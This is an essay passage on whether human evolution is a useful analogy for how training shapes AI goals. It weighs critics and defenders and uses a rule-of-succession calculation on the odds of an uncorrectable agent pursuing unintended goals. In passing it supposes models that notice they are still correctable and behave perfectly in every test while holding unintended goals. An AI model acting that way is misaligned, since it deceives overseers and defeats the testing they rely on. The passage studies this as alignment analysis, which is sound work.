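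A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares says *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses human evolution only for the weaker lesson that the link between training and goals is complicated. On his reading, the book then adds that the complications are hard to find and fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its values or built other AIs. William MacAskill's list of advantages that developers have over evolution would then count against these added claims, not against the comparison itself. A critic replied that very few readers would read the book so narrowly. Whichever reading is correct, the strong conclusion depends on the added claims, and people can test some of those directly on AI systems.

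### What else the analogy predicts

One critic asks whether the comparison with evolution has ever predicted anything about neural networks apart from disaster. It doesn't explain why one version of gradient descent works better than another, for example. If a comparison is useless everywhere else, he sees little reason to trust it about goals. A defender answered with a list of matches, including these:

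| In evolution | In training |
|---|---|
| A species adapts to one niche and does badly outside it | A network fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones |
| A species in a new environment loses structures it no longer needs | A network that trains on a new task loses older skills |
| Mutation rates can be too high or too low | Learning rates can be too high or too low |
| Some chemical will poison almost any organism | Some specially designed input will fool almost any network |
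| Resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics | Networks that train to resist such inputs usually perform worse overall |

The critic objects that the defender found these matches after the facts were known. He adds that the best learning rate usually falls during training, and that he knows of nothing similar in evolution. The defender replies that complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so a clever person could have predicted the falling rate, though he doesn't claim that anyone did.

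The critic thinks brains have a better record than evolution of inspiring advances in AI. Brains inspired convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, and experience replay, in which a system trains again on stored experiences. He knows of no advance that evolution inspired. Evolution did inspire evolution strategies and population-based training, but developers train most networks without either. The defender also fairly points out that a comparison can correctly predict general facts without inspiring inventions.

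The list is some evidence that the high-level description is at least partly accurate, since both processes adapt a system to the conditions it meets and can leave it fragile in others. None of the matches concerns motives, so they do little to support predictions about kindness or the desire for power.

### Childhood as the closer comparison

Soares has used ice cream to illustrate how strangely goals can turn out. People like ice cream, and prefer it frozen to melted, rather than favoring whatever food would best spread their genes. The critic who asked about predictions objects that evolution did not directly give people this preference. Children learn to like ice cream because they find eating it rewarding, which in the critic's view makes the outcome much less mysterious.

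Like Byrnes, Pope therefore prefers to compare training with learning within a lifetime. Both start with partly random connections and adjust them through prediction and reward, and both involve a great deal of language. He claims only that this comparison is more informative than the one with evolution, which he calls a very low bar. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. Both views have some basis, since gradient descent makes lasting changes to connections, as childhood does, but also produces a system that can learn, as evolution did.

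The choice of comparison can greatly change a forecast. In a draft report on when AI might transform the world, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all of animal evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations. Her estimate based on one human lifetime was about 10²⁴, smaller by a factor of 10¹⁷. She gave the evolution figure a weight of 10%. By December 2021 the largest training runs had reached about 10²⁴ operations without transforming the world, so the lifetime figure was not accurate either, even though lifetime learning is the more similar process.

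Mowshowitz complains that Pope often cites similarities between people and AI when they favour optimism, although he could easily find differences there too. Pope answers that brains and networks share causes that play similar roles in both. For instance, brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, so more efficient designs must be possible. This inference is sound, but it only shows that something is possible, and evolution supports inferences of that kind too. Humans are proof that a process can select for one thing and produce an intelligent being that wants another. Neither example shows how likely AI development is to produce the same result.

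### When direct evidence replaces evolution

Another view is that evolution gave people a reasonable first guess, which evidence about real networks has since replaced. The critic of the analogy's track record says that someone who knew nothing about neural networks would do better to reason from evolution than from a car or a rock, but that anyone who knows a little about networks doesn't need the comparison. Another writer compares this to forecasting deaths in a coming war, where the average for past wars is a fair starting point but information about the particular war soon matters far more.

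A simple formula shows when this happens. Suppose we want the probability that an AI agent will pursue an unintended goal once people can no longer correct it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives

(cases with an unintended goal + 1) / (all cases + 2)

With no cases, the estimated probability of an unintended goal is 1/2. Counting human evolution as one such case raises it to 2/3. Researchers might then put 100 trained models in the relevant situation and find an unintended goal in five.

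| Evidence from trained models | Estimate without evolution | Estimate with evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| 100 models, each a full case | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| 100 models, each a hundredth of a case | 35% | 51% |

In the second row, evolution adds less than one percentage point, even though it has as much weight as any trained model. The third row is for tests that only slightly resemble the real situation, perhaps because the models are much weaker than the future agent or because they detect that people can still correct them. The 100 tests then count as a single case, and evolution adds 16 percentage points. If an agent with an unintended goal would behave perfectly in every test, the results should be given no weight, and the estimates return to those in the first row.

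In the third row, evolution still counts as a full case, which a critic would dispute. If it also counts as a hundredth of a case, it adds only about 0.2 points. Anyone who relies on evolution despite the tests therefore has to argue that early humans resemble a future AI more closely than current models do in the respect that matters. Davis's pessimist could say that humans became generally intelligent and gained the power to remake their surroundings, which no tested model has done. Pope could reply that future models will probably learn far more like current models than like early humans, and that developers can keep testing models as they become more capable.
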